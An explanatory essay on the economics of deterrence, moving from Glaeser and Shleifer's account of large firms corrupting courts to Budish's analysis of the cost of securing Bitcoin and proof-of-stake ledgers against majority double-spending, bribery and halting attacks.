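| Regulation: pay for missing precautions, accident or not | 2 × S | 500 |

Accidents are rare, so a court that acts only after an accident has to impose a very large fine. An inspector can impose smaller, more frequent fines, which firms have less reason to evade. But regulation also forces precautions on some firms that do not need them. Above a size of 500, no rule in the example works, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that it is then better to have no rule than to have firms waste money on corrupting officials. They disagree with Becker about large fines, because raising the fine may only give the firm more reason to subvert the court.

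The advantage of regulation depends on when firms pay for subversion. The figures above fit a firm that pays X only when it is about to be fined, but Glaeser and Shleifer describe the spending as an investment that firms make in advance. A firm that pays in advance would compare X with the cost of precautions, which is the same under regulation as under negligence, so regulation would control no larger firms than the negligence rule does. In either case, a firm can grow too big for the law to control if X stays fixed.

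The historical evidence begins with the growth of firms. A large but incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 American manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million. Over the same period, railways and factories made accidents more common and more deadly, and by 1900 industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year.

Glaeser and Shleifer then cite many accounts of wealthy interests corrupting the courts. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each acquired judges and legislators who issued rulings on request. The fight ended in the New York legislature, where both sides bribed openly and Gould won by paying larger bribes to more legislators. In Minneapolis, somebody offered $28,000 to the foreman of a jury trying a corrupt mayor. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received an average of eight months'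 pay, and about 40 per cent received nothing. From 1887, Congress and the states gave regulators much of the courts' work, including railway prices and food and drug safety.

This evidence shows that rich litigants corrupted courts, but it is weaker evidence that the growth of firms was the cause. Glaeser and Shleifer do not measure what it cost to subvert a court in 1830 or in 1890, and much of their evidence comes from campaigning journalists looking for scandals. The low payments to workers' families also have a legal explanation. Families had to prove that the employer was negligent, and they lost if the worker or a colleague had been careless too. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that manufacturers' political pressure helped produce those rules, which would make the rules themselves a product of subversion.

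They also argue that reform had to wait until enough voters were suffering from the failures of the courts. Firms had become large years or even decades before the reforms, so size alone cannot explain why regulation arrived when it did. A comparison from the 1990s gives the theory some further support. The Czech Republic left its new stock market largely to the courts, and the market collapsed amid widespread fraud, while Poland set up a strict independent regulator and its market grew quickly. But the two countries may have differed in many other ways that affected the outcome.

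Critics have mostly attacked the preference for regulators over courts. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that regulators are as open to bias and subversion as courts, so neither is better in general. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that industries often captured their regulators later in the twentieth century, but they think corrupt judges were the greater danger in 1900. Shleifer (2012), in *The Failure of Judges and the Rise of Regulators*, still attributes the spread of regulation to courts that are expensive, unpredictable and biased. The dispute does not affect the point about size, since a firm that can subvert both courts and regulators has even less to fear from growing.

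But the cost of subversion can rise with the sum at stake, because two equally powerful firms in a dispute can each outbid the other for a judge. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret several reforms of the period as attempts to make subversion more expensive or firms smaller. Civil service rules weakened the political machines through which businesses chose judges, and antitrust laws broke up some of the largest companies.

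### Which limit comes first

A poor offender's wealth limits how much a court can take from him. He has too little to lose to need to corrupt the court, and could not afford to anyway. A large firm can pay heavy fines, so the limit on its punishment is more likely to be what it would cost to corrupt the court. Raising the fine beyond these limits does not deter either offender. More reliable detection helps with both, but only until conviction is certain.

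A posted bond is easier to match to the stakes, because the parties can set it separately for each transaction and refuse to deal if the bond is too small. It can also be cheap for those who have the money. A bank's general assets can serve as collateral while still earning a return, and Budish puts the cost at less than 1 per cent of the collateral per year. The bond cannot exceed what the participant, or a willing backer, can afford to risk.

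Somebody also has to decide when to seize the bond. Some blockchains try to automate this decision, while ordinary collateral depends on a court. If 1 million is enough to corrupt that court, a bond of 10 million deters cheating no better than one of 1 million.

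## What it costs to secure an open ledger

Bitcoin, proposed in 2008 by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, lets strangers pay each other without revealing who they are and without relying on a bank or a court. A court can't punish a cheat it can't find, so Bitcoin protects against fraud by making the record of payments expensive to alter. Budish concludes from three short equations that this expense must rise in proportion to the value of an attack.

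### How Bitcoin keeps a single record

In a public spreadsheet of payments that anyone can edit, digital signatures would stop thieves from spending other people's money, because only an account's owner can produce them. But an owner could still promise the same coins to two people, or delete a payment she had already made. A bank prevents this by keeping the record itself. Without a bank, the users need some other way to agree on which payments happened and in what order.

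Bitcoin groups payments into blocks of one or two thousand, and people called miners use computers to compete to add the next block. Each miner combines some pending payments with a digital fingerprint of the previous block, then looks for a number that gives the new block a fingerprint beginning with a long row of zeros. The only method is trial and error. The fingerprint of a block from January 2024 begins with 19 zeros, which about one guess in 75 billion trillion would produce. Checking a winning number, however, takes almost no work. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty about every two weeks so that a miner adds a block every ten minutes on average, however many machines are competing.

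The winner receives newly created bitcoins and the fees users attached to their payments. The number of new coins started at 50 per block and halves roughly every four years. It has been 3.125 since April 2024.

Because each block contains the fingerprint of the one before, anyone who changes an old payment has to redo the work for that block and all later ones. If there are competing versions of the record, miners follow the longest-chain rule, which treats the version with the most computing work behind it as official. A miner who extends another version earns nothing if that version loses. As long as honest miners control most of the computing power, their chain grows fastest and stays the longest.

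An attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together can use the same rule to spend his coins twice:

1. He sends bitcoins to an exchange to sell them for dollars, and honest miners record the payment in a block.
2. In secret, he starts a rival chain from the block just before that one. In his version, the same coins go to another account that he controls.
3. The exchange waits for several more blocks, known as the escrow period, and then hands over the dollars. The usual wait is six blocks, or about an hour.
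4. When his secret chain is longer than the public one, he publishes it. It becomes the official record, and the payment to the exchange disappears. He now has both the dollars and the coins.

Budish (2018) points out in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* that an attacker with a majority of the computing power still can't take coins from other people's accounts, because he would have to forge their signatures. He can only reverse his own recent payments and keep other people's payments out of the record. The value of a double-spending attack therefore depends on how much he can buy or sell before anyone notices, rather than on the total value of all bitcoins.

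### Three equations

In Budish's argument, N is the amount of computing power that honest miners run, and c is the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes that a block takes, including electricity and machine rental. The reward for each block is p.

Anyone can start mining. If the miners' total cost were less than the reward, mining would be profitable and more people would join. If it were more, some would leave. The total cost therefore settles at the reward:

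N × c = p.

Budish puts the average reward in recent years at about $250,000 per block. Miners as a group would then spend about $250,000 every ten minutes, or $36 million a day, and make no profit beyond a normal return on their equipment.

Now consider an outsider who wants to attack. He needs A times as much computing power as the honest miners, where A is greater than 1, and he needs it for as long as honest miners take to produce t blocks. The attack does not pay if it costs more than V, the value of the attack:

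A × t × N × c > V.

Since N × c equals p, the two conditions combine into one:

p > V / (A × t).

The product A × t is the cost of the attack measured in block rewards. If an attack costs as much as 20 rewards, each reward must be more than a twentieth of what an attacker could steal. If that amount grows a thousandfold, the reward has to grow a thousandfold too. Users have to pay the reward every ten minutes for as long as they want to be safe, even though the attacker would collect only once.

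Most computer security is much cheaper than this for the defender. Encrypting a file takes a moment, while guessing the key could take longer than the age of the universe. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency project Ethereum, complained in 2016 that attacking a mined blockchain costs as much as defending it.

### The cost in dollars

To express the condition in dollars, Budish has to estimate how long an attack takes. In his base case, the attacker spreads his fraudulent payments over six blocks and the recipients wait for six more, so the attack lasts at least 12 blocks, or two hours.

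A "51% attack" is cheapest when the attacker has about 1.43 times the honest miners' power, rather than the bare majority the name suggests. At that level, the attack takes an average of 14 blocks' time and costs 20 rewards. An attacker with only 5 per cent more power than the honest miners will still win eventually, but he often falls behind at first and catches up slowly, so on average he needs about 57 blocks' time and spends 59 rewards. With twice the honest miners' power he needs only about 12 blocks' time, but the extra machines raise the cost to 24 rewards.

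The reward for each block must therefore be at least 5 per cent of the value of an attack. Bitcoin adds about 144 blocks a day, so its users have to pay 7.2 times the value of an attack every day, or about 2,600 times that value every year. Deterring a $1 billion attack would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and deterring a $40 billion attack would cost about $105 trillion a year, as much as world GDP in 2023.

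Spread over the 2,000 payments in a block, the cost per payment is 0.0025 per cent of the value of an attack. When the most anyone could steal was $1,000, that was 2.5 cents. If the most anyone could steal were $1 billion, it would be $25,000. Even someone buying a cup of coffee would pay that much, because every payment in a block has the same protection whatever its size.

The same condition gives the largest attack that a given reward can deter. A reward of $250,000 deters attacks worth up to 20 times as much, or $5 million. The reward has since fallen. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* showed a price of $58,576 per bitcoin around the end of November 2026. At that price, 3.125 new coins are worth about $183,000, which deters attacks worth up to about $3.7 million, leaving aside fees. This figure could soon be out of date, since Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice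 Below $20* (2026) reported record pressure on miners' revenue in early December.

Recipients can make an attack more expensive by waiting longer before they hand anything over:

| Time spent making payments and waiting | Cost of the cheapest attack, in block rewards | Reward needed per block, as a share of the prize | Yearly cost of deterring a $1 billion attack | Largest attack that a $183,000 reward deters |
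|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.7 | 27% | $14.1 trillion | $0.7 million |
| 1 hour | 11.7 | 8.6% | $4.5 trillion | $2.1 million |
| 2 hours (base case) | 20 | 5% | $2.6 trillion | $3.7 million |
| 6 hours | 50 | 2% | $1.0 trillion | $9.2 million |
| 1 day | 174 | 0.57% | $301 billion | $32 million |
| 1 week | 1,099 | 0.09% | $48 billion | $201 million |

A week's delay makes the ledger about 55 times cheaper to secure than in the base case, but few people want a payment system that takes a week. The table also holds the prize fixed, although an attacker with more time could make more fraudulent payments.

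Budish therefore tries a second calculation, in which the attacker can double-spend as much per block as honest users normally send. If he does this for an hour and recipients wait an hour after each payment, the reward has to be 30 per cent of the honest payments in each block. If recipients wait a day, it falls to 3.3 per cent, roughly what credit cards cost. But if the attacker can keep making payments for a day and recipients wait only an hour, it rises to nearly 80 per cent.

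These figures are rough. Budish notes that a real attacker would seek out unusually large transactions, which would raise the cost of security, but would also have to share the blocks with honest users, which would lower it. Some critics of his first draft objected that nobody could double-spend a billion dollars with Bitcoin as it was then. He accepts that such attacks would be hard at present, but his argument is about what would happen if ordinary finance moved onto such ledgers. In ordinary finance a billion dollars is a small sum, less than 0.2 per cent of a day's trading in US government bonds.

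### An attack that pays for itself

So far the attacker has paid for all his computing power and received nothing for it except the stolen money. But once his chain becomes the official record, he also owns the rewards for every block in it. In the base case, with a reward of $250,000 per block, he spends about $5 million to mine about 20 blocks and receives about $5 million in rewards, so the attack costs him almost nothing overall.

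Budish proves that the net cost of a majority attack is zero if the attacker's computing costs no more than the honest miners', the difficulty of mining doesn't change during the attack, and the attack doesn't lower the price of the currency. This is because a majority of the computing power decides which blocks are valid, so the rewards that cover an honest miner's costs also cover those of an attacker with a majority.

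The attack costs the attacker some money if these conditions are slightly off. If his computing is 10 per cent more expensive than the honest miners', he loses $500,000. If the difficulty is 10 per cent higher on his chain, he mines about 18 blocks instead of 20 and loses about $450,000. If the price of bitcoin falls by 10 per cent, his rewards are worth $500,000 less, and the coins he took back also lose a tenth of their value.

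Budish calls the complete absence of such costs unrealistic and treats the theorem as a benchmark. But the theorem implies that the base case may overstate the ledger's security. If the only cost left is the 10 per cent for more expensive computing, an attack costs two rewards instead of 20. Each reward would then have to be half the value of an attack, and the $183,000 reward would deter only attacks worth up to about $370,000. Budish credits others with results similar to the theorem, including the economist Alex Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Bitcoin is Less Secure than Most People Think* (2019).

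In *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, Gans and Halaburda (2023) find that some attackers would make money even if they stole nothing. Their attacker was mining honestly before the attack and controls more than half of the existing computing power. The extra profit comes from fees. When more payments are waiting than will fit in a block, miners include those that offer the highest fees.

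Suppose a miner has 60 per cent of the computing power, so she mines six blocks in the time the network normally takes to produce ten. In that time, users submit enough payments to fill five blocks at $20,000 in fees per block, and plenty more at $10,000 per block. When everyone is honest, the ten blocks contain equal amounts of each kind, so her six blocks earn $90,000 in fees. If she attacks, she still mines six blocks with the same machines, but hers are now the only ones that count. She can fill five with the higher-fee payments and the sixth with lower-fee ones, earning $110,000. Her costs and new coins are unchanged, so she is $20,000 better off.

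A miner without a majority could do the same by renting machines from other miners, who would accept slightly more than they earn by mining honestly. An outsider who brings new machines has no such advantage. He has to outpace the entire existing network, so blocks on his chain are no scarcer than usual. But if he stops as soon as he is one block ahead, his only net loss comes from the lower fees on the payments in the extra block.

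A 2 per cent fall in the price of bitcoin would cost the miner more than the $20,000 she gained, because the new coins in her six blocks are worth about $1.1 million at the late-November price. Gans and Halaburda leave such price changes out of their model to isolate the incentives that the protocol itself creates. They find that new miners can also remove the profit. While the attacker's machines work on the secret chain, the public chain slows down and its fees rise, which attracts competitors. If equally efficient miners join at once, the attacker needs as much power as the whole original network, and the attack has a positive cost again.

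The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on the cost of mining for protection. The published version, *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Proof of Work Blockchains*, concludes that a secure network also needs social safeguards outside the protocol. It adds that outsiders are less likely to notice this kind of attack. An attacker who profits only from fees does not defraud an exchange that could raise the alarm.

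### Nakamoto trust and Schelling trust

Budish compares "Nakamoto trust", which Bitcoin provides, with "Schelling trust", which depends on future dealings between the same parties. Someone who cheats in a lasting relationship pays a stock cost, the loss of a whole asset, while an attacker on Bitcoin pays only a flow cost, the expense of running enough machines for a few hours.

| | What a cheat loses | What honesty costs |
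|---|---|---|
| Schelling trust | The value of the whole relationship | Nothing more, once the relationship exists |
| Nakamoto trust | The cost of outspending honest miners during the attack | The same spending by honest miners, all the time |

A supplier who expects to earn $50 million a year from a customer indefinitely has a relationship worth $1 billion at 5 per cent interest, which is enough to deter a theft of up to that amount. In the base case, deterring the same theft on a mined ledger costs $2.6 trillion a year, more than 50,000 times as much. The supplier earns the $50 million by doing useful work, whereas the miners' spending goes on electricity and machines whose only purpose is to make the record hard to change.

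Miners have no comparable future income to lose, because free entry removes the extra profit that keeps Klein and Leffler's sellers honest. A miner who attacks and then leaves can earn as much elsewhere. Budish compares this to a brand that customers trust only to the extent of its latest advertising spending.

Schelling trust has the drawback that the parties must recognise each other. Bitcoin works between strangers who will never deal with each other again, but they pay for this through the cost of mining. Budish expects people who badly need anonymity to keep paying. In the base case, deterring a $10 million attack adds about $250 to each payment, which may be less than a criminal would spend to move a large amount of cash.

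### Do larger ledgers become safer?

Chiu and Koeppl (2019), in *The Economics of Cryptocurrencies*, also start from the condition that double spending must be unprofitable. They too find mining wasteful, and estimate that Bitcoin does about 500 times as much economic harm as 2 per cent inflation in an ordinary monetary economy. But in their model, unlike Budish's, a cryptocurrency becomes more secure as it becomes more valuable.

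According to Budish, this is because their attacker double-spends a single transaction of fixed size. Suppose the transaction is worth $1,000. In a small system with a reward of $10 per block, an attack costs 20 rewards, or $200, so the attacker profits. As more people use the currency, its price rises, and the dollar value of the reward rises with it. When the reward reaches $10,000, the same attack costs $200,000, far more than the $1,000 the attacker could steal.

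Budish replies that no attacker would limit himself in this way. He compares the fixed-size result to noting that double-spending for a cappuccino was less attractive in 2024 than in 2009. Someone who controls a majority can reverse any number of his own payments at once, from many accounts and across many blocks, and he will make them as large as he can. If the currency is popular, he has more places to sell coins and can find buyers who accept larger amounts.

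The two sides agree on the condition for security but differ on how fast the value of an attack grows compared with the reward. If the value of an attack stays fixed, a growing ledger becomes safer, as Chiu and Koeppl say. If it grows at the same rate as the reward, the ledger stays equally safe but costs more to run. If it grows faster, the ledger becomes less safe.

A rise in the price of bitcoin is an example of equal growth. The reward is mostly new coins, so when the price rises tenfold, so do the reward and the dollar value of any given number of stolen coins. Without fees, the base-case limit in bitcoins is always 20 times the number of new coins per block, whatever the price. It has fallen from 1,000 bitcoins at the start to 62.5 today. The halvings have therefore made the ledger less secure against a theft of a given number of coins, and they will continue to do so unless fees make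 up the difference.

More users could also raise the largest sum that passes through the ledger. In 2023 Bitcoin's busiest two hours carried about five times the two-hour average, so an attacker may be able to hide much more than an average amount. Recipients could try to limit what an attacker can steal by refusing large payments or waiting longer before accepting them. But an attacker could divide his payments among many recipients, and a ledger that cannot settle large sums quickly is less useful for finance. It therefore seems much more realistic to assume, as Budish does, that the value of a majority attack grows with honest use than to assume that it is fixed.

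Many small payments can share the cost of securing a ledger, much as a society shares the cost of its courts, provided that the largest possible theft stays the same. If a block could hold a thousand times as many payments, the reward needed to deter a given attack would not change, so the cost per payment would fall to a thousandth. For a $1 billion attack, it would fall from $25,000 to $25. Budish considers this promising, although larger blocks might also hold more of an attacker's payments. Another option is to settle small payments elsewhere and record only the totals on the blockchain, but then users have to trust whoever keeps the other records.

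### The price of anonymity and free entry

Named participants who need permission to join can keep a shared ledger much more cheaply than an open group can. If ten banks run one together, an attacker cannot simply hire machines and outvote them. A bank that tampers with the record can expect a lawsuit and the loss of its partners' business. The banks mainly have to worry about breakdowns and break-ins, so the traditional test, based only on the fraction of machines that misbehave, makes sense for them. The cost of running such a ledger need not rise with the sums recorded on it.

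Free entry alone does not explain why an open ledger is so expensive to secure. If new miners could not enter, the existing ones would spend less than the reward on computing and keep the difference as profit. That would make the ledger easier to attack for an outsider who could still acquire enough machines, so the reward would still have to meet Budish's minimum. Keeping newcomers out improves security only if it also keeps out attackers, or if the other members can identify a cheater and exclude them from future profits. Free entry may even help against an attack by an existing majority, since Gans and Halaburda found that new competitors can remove the attacker's profit.

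The three equations apply to any ledger that anyone can join. This includes ledgers where participants vote with deposited coins instead of computing power, if an attacker can get his deposit back. The 5 per cent figure and the table of waiting times apply only to mining under the longest-chain rule.

A victim, such as an exchange that lost money, could also fight back by hiring enough computing power to make the original chain the longest again. Budish accepts that this could deter attackers in theory, but every large user would have to be ready to do it at short notice. The exchange could instead ask the police to trace the attacker. That would add a real penalty, but only by bringing back the courts and the loss of anonymity that Bitcoin was supposed to avoid.

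The calculations also assume that the attacker can use or sell his equipment afterwards. If the attack made the equipment worthless, he would lose far more than a few hours' running costs. Budish suggests this may be why nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin when he wrote.

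## Confiscating the attacker's deposit

Budish accepts one exception to his argument. Since 2013 most Bitcoin mining has used specialised chips that have no other purpose. If an attack made those chips worthless, the attacker would lose their full value (a stock cost) instead of paying only to use them during the attack (a flow cost).

To estimate that stock, Budish assumes that 40 per cent of mining costs go on machines and the rest on electricity. With a reward of $250,000 per block, the machines then earn their owners about $100,000 every ten minutes. Chips go out of date quickly and mining is risky, so he assumes that owners need a return of 50 per cent a year, or about 0.0008 per cent per ten minutes. The machines must therefore be worth

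$100,000 / 0.000008 = $12.5 billion.

As a check, he finds that enough new machines to match the whole network would have cost about $11.5 billion in 2023.

An outside attacker needs at least as many machines as the honest miners, so he would lose about $12.5 billion. In the base case, where he loses only his running costs, the same reward deters attacks worth up to $5 million. Losing the machines makes the ledger about 2,500 times cheaper to secure. If µ is the share of mining costs that goes on machines and r is the return their owners need per block, the condition for security becomes

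p > (r/µ) × V.

In this example r/µ is 0.002 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the base case. Deterring a $1 billion attack would cost about $1 billion a year instead of $2.6 trillion. The cost still grows in proportion to the value of an attack, but a rich economy could afford it. Deterring a $100 billion attack would cost just over $100 billion a year, while the United States spends about $300 billion on police, courts and prisons.

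### A crash punishes everyone

A ledger can't seize an attacker's computers, but they might still lose their value if news of the attack made the currency crash. The computers can lose value faster than the currency does. Suppose the price of bitcoin falls permanently by 20 per cent, so the reward drops from $250,000 to $200,000. Electricity still costs $150,000, which leaves $50,000 for the computers instead of $100,000, so they lose half their value. If the price fell by 40 per cent, the reward would cover only the electricity, and the computers would be worthless.

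But a crash also harms honest miners and everyone who holds the currency, and an attacker who had bet on a fall in the price would profit from it. The price also doesn't always crash after an attack. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) notes that after three attacks on smaller currencies, the price fell once, stayed about the same once and rose once.

Miners may help an attacker even if they know that a successful attack would make their machines less valuable. Leshno, Pass and Shi, in *Can open decentralized ledgers be economically secure?*, consider an attacker who owns no machines and bribes miners to work on his chain. Suppose 1,000 miners each own machines worth $12.5 million, and a successful attack would halve the machines' value, costing the miners $6.25 billion in total. The attacker offers 1 per cent more than the normal reward for each block on his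 chain, and pays whether or not the attack succeeds. A single miner has almost no influence on the outcome and will lose $6.25 million if the attack succeeds, whether he helps or not, so he does better by taking the bribe.

The attacker keeps the ordinary rewards on his chain, which cover most of the bribes. If he needs 20 blocks and the currency falls by 20 per cent, he pays about $5.05 million in bribes and receives coins worth $4 million, so the attack costs him about $1 million, a tiny fraction of the harm to the miners. A miner large enough to stop the attack by refusing would also demand compensation for his own losses, so Leshno and colleagues conclude that concentrated mining makes this kind of bribery more expensive.

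The users could also agree to change the puzzle that miners solve, which would make the attacker's chips useless, along with those of honest miners. Budish adds that this could work only once if the new puzzle were solved on ordinary computers, because the next attacker would again have only running costs to lose.

### Deposits that the protocol can destroy

Under proof of stake, participants called validators secure the ledger with coins instead of computing power. They lock up coins as a deposit, or stake, and vote on new blocks, with votes weighted by stake. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, switched from mining to proof of stake in September 2022.

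The deposits exist only as entries on the ledger, so the protocol can destroy a cheater's deposit without affecting anyone else's. This penalty, called slashing, resembles the seizure of a posted bond in contract law, except that a program triggers the seizure.

The program needs proof of guilt, which the voting rule supplies. In Ethereum and similar systems, a block becomes final only when validators with two-thirds of all deposits have signed it. Suppose there are 90 validators with equal deposits, and an attacker gets two conflicting blocks finalized to spend the same coins twice. Each block needs 60 signatures, for a total of 120, so at least 30 validators must have signed both. Honest validators never do this, and nobody can forge their signatures, so the signatures on the two blocks identify guilty validators who hold at least a third of all deposits.

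If slashing always worked, a double-spending attack would cost at least a third of all deposits. Deterring a $1 billion attack would require deposits of just over $3 billion. If validators wanted 5 per cent a year for locking up their money, users would pay them about $150 million a year.

But the attacker can lose no more than his deposit is worth. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) points out that a new ledger whose coins are cheap therefore cannot safely support valuable applications, and that a fall in the price of its coins makes it easier to attack. A ledger can also record assets other than its own coins, such as digital dollars. If the total value of those assets grows while the price of the coins stays the same, the gain from defection rises but the loss does not.

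### When a protocol can punish only the guilty

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, studied when slashing can work. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if, while the prices of coins and equipment stay fixed, honest participants can always recover their full investment and anyone who makes the ledger contradict itself loses part of theirs.

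They proved three theorems, which differ in how reliable the participants and the network are:

| Attacker's share of resources | Honest participants | Messages | Can a protocol punish only the attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more | May go offline | Arrive within a known time | No |
| A third or more | Always online | May take arbitrarily long | No |
| Less than two-thirds | Always online | Arrive within a known time, perhaps weeks | Yes, with proof of stake |

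The first theorem covers Bitcoin and all typical ledgers that follow the longest-chain rule. Such a ledger has to keep working when many participants are offline. Suppose two groups have equal resources, and one of them is dishonest. The dishonest group ignores the other and builds its own record, exactly as it would if the other group were offline, then publishes it later. Someone who has just joined sees two records, each apparently built while the other group was offline. Any rule that punished the dishonest group would also punish the honest one if their roles were reversed, so the protocol can't punish attackers without risking punishing honest participants.

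In the second theorem, honest participants are always online, but the network may fail for an unknown length of time. In the attack, the validators form three equal groups, and only the middle one is dishonest. Messages between the two honest groups are not getting through. The middle group tells each honest group that it has heard nothing from the other, and signs a different block with each. Validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have now signed each block, so both blocks become final. Before the honest groups can compare their records, the dishonest validators withdraw their deposits and sell them, so even a crash in the coin's price would not hurt them.

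The third theorem is positive. Budish and colleagues designed a protocol that normally runs at the speed of the network, but assumes that in an emergency honest validators can reach each other within some longer period, such as a week, by telephone if necessary. It does three things to make sure the punishment arrives in time:

1. Validators vote on each block in three rounds instead of the usual two. If conflicting blocks become final, this ensures that every honest validator soon receives proof of who signed both.
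2. Validators who want to leave have to wait for their deposits until there has been time for such proof to arrive.
3. The honest validators then agree on a new starting point for the ledger, which keeps the earlier payments and destroys the guilty deposits.

The last step works only if the attacker has less than two-thirds of the deposits. If he controls 59 of 90 equal deposits, he loses at least 30 for signing both blocks. That leaves him with at most 29 of the remaining 60, so the honest validators have a majority and can restart the ledger without him.

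Ethereum resembles this protocol in several ways, and Budish and colleagues argue that their results justify two of its less popular rules. Validators have to wait to withdraw their deposits because honest validators need time to discover an attack. Validators also pay penalties for going offline because slashing relies on honest validators being online.

### Why punishment stops at two-thirds

An attacker with less than two-thirds of the deposits cannot finalise a block without signatures from some honest validators. Honest validators therefore see every final block and can soon discover a conflict. An attacker with two-thirds can finalise blocks alone and keep them secret.

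Tas and colleagues describe how he can use this to escape punishment. He helps to run the public ledger as usual while secretly signing a second version of it. On the public ledger, he withdraws his deposits and leaves. Then he publishes the secret version. Newcomers can't tell which version came first. The double signatures prove that he broke the rules, but he has no deposit left to destroy. *Babylon* (2022) proves that if the protocol had to punish someone who still had a deposit, it might choose an honest validator. A smaller attacker may be able to do the same with old signing keys bought from former validators, who have little reason not to sell them.

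Tas and colleagues prove that no proof-of-stake protocol can guarantee both that it will keep processing payments and that it can always slash attackers, unless users trust something outside the protocol. Budish and colleagues translate this result into their own model, where a protocol that must keep working when up to a third of the deposits belong to dishonest participants cannot guarantee that it will punish an attacker who holds two-thirds.

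The effect on the attacker's costs is abrupt. Suppose honest validators have deposited $30 billion:

| Attacker's share | Attacker's deposit | Smallest loss from slashing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | $20 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 50 per cent | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 60 per cent | $45 billion | $25 billion |
| Two-thirds | $60 billion | None, if he withdraws first |

The attacker with two-thirds still has to finance his deposit. If he could borrow $60 billion for a month at 5 per cent a year, he would pay $250 million in interest, a hundredth of what the attacker with 60 per cent would lose. Borrowing so much would be very difficult, and buying that many coins would push up their price. But he can expect to get nearly all of the money back, so the main obstacle is raising it.

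Budish compares such an attacker to someone who controls the legal system. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the firms that outgrew American courts could gain that control by paying a fixed amount. Here, control becomes more expensive as total deposits grow, but the attacker can recover the investment. Slashing can therefore be incentive compatible for every validator until one of them, or a group acting together, becomes large enough to avoid it.

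One response is to raise the threshold. If a block needed signatures from 90 per cent of the deposits, an attacker would have to control that share to finalise a secret version alone. But anyone with slightly more than 10 per cent could then stop the ledger by refusing to sign.

Users can also identify the genuine version of the ledger by relying on a source the attacker doesn't control. In practice, they ask people they trust. These people need time to agree, so validators have to wait to withdraw their deposits. Tas and colleagues put the wait at 13 days for Ethereum and 21 for ledgers in the Cosmos network when they wrote. Instead, they propose recording regular summaries of a proof-of-stake ledger on Bitcoin to show which version came first. This would cut the wait to less than five hours and cost under $10,000 a year. But if the attacker records a summary of blocks that he keeps hidden,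 users have to stop accepting new blocks until he reveals them.

*Bitcoin Staking* (2024) proposes keeping the deposits themselves on Bitcoin, so that an attacker who takes over the other ledger cannot use it to release them. The guarantee holds only if Bitcoin is secure and at least one member of a supervising committee is honest. Both proposals therefore depend on a ledger that can itself deter attacks only up to a certain size.

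According to Ethereum's official documentation, which Budish quotes, the only real defences against an attacker with two-thirds of the stake are the enormous cost of acquiring that much and the "social layer", meaning that users agree among themselves to abandon the attacker's version of the blockchain. Budish doubts that a bank with billions at stake would want to depend on such an informal community, and he expects the courts would become involved.

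### Stopping the ledger

An attacker with just a third of the deposits can stop a ledger that requires signatures from two-thirds by not signing. This doesn't prove guilt, since an honest validator whose computer has failed doesn't sign either. Ethereum therefore takes money from validators that don't sign, slowly at first and then faster.

Budish estimated what it would cost to halt Ethereum under its rules of April 2024, and what it would cost if blocks needed signatures from 90 per cent of deposits. Both costs are shares of the honest validators' total deposits:

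| Length of halt | Cost under the two-thirds rule | Cost under a 90 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Two days | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| One week | 4.68% | 1.04% |
| Two weeks | 20.53% | 4.56% |

If honest deposits were $50 billion, stopping the ledger would cost an attacker $45 million for one day and about $10 billion for two weeks. The penalties therefore deter long halts much better than short ones. A trader who could avoid a $100 million loss by blocking payments for one day would still profit.

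Budish and colleagues consider a halt less serious than a contradictory record, just as a bank's computers failing for a few hours is less serious than money vanishing from an account. But Budish warns that halts would become a significant risk if mainstream finance came to depend on Ethereum. A halt can also delay slashing, because a stopped ledger cannot process the order to destroy a deposit.

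### Defences without a deposit

Leshno and colleagues accept the risk of a halt to prevent theft. Their protocol, Stubborn Nakamoto, lets anyone mine, as Bitcoin does, and has no deposits. Unlike Bitcoin users, its users wait before accepting a block that has enough later blocks on top of it to count as final. They wait for twice the longest time a message can take to arrive. If they hear of an equally well-established conflicting block during that time, they stop. Otherwise, they accept the first block and ignore any later block that contradicts it.

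Suppose messages take at most an hour, and Alice starts waiting at noon. If Bob starts waiting on a conflicting block by 1 p.m., Alice hears about it by 2 p.m. and stops. If he starts after 1 p.m., he has already heard about Alice's block, so he stops. Either way, they don't both accept their blocks, however much computing power an attacker has.

Bitcoin's security assumes that messages arrive quickly enough and that honest participants control most of the computing power. Stubborn Nakamoto needs only the first assumption to keep its record consistent, and needs an honest majority only to keep running. This is consistent with the first theorem of Budish and colleagues, which concerns protocols that have to keep running when the attacker controls half the resources. An attacker with a majority can stop Stubborn Nakamoto but cannot use it to spend coins twice. Budish points out that somebody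 outside the protocol, such as a court, would then have to restart it.

Moroz and colleagues work out when a victim, such as an exchange, would deter an attacker by threatening to counterattack. The two can take turns attacking until one gives up. Two assumptions favour the exchange. The first is that each attack leaves less to gain, for example because it lowers the price of the currency. The second is that the exchange loses customers' trust if it gives up, while the anonymous attacker has no reputation to lose.

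Suppose the disputed coins are worth $10,000 and lose $1,000 of value with every attack or counterattack. Each attack or counterattack costs $1,500 to make, and giving up would cost the exchange $1,200 in reputation. By the attacker's fifth attack, the coins would be worth $2,000, so he would gain $500 if the exchange then gave up. But the exchange would spend $1,500 to recover coins worth $1,000, because losing $500 is better than losing $1,200. The coins would then be worth nothing to the attacker and he would stop, so he has no reason to make the fifth attack. The same argument applies to the fourth attack and each earlier one, so he never starts.

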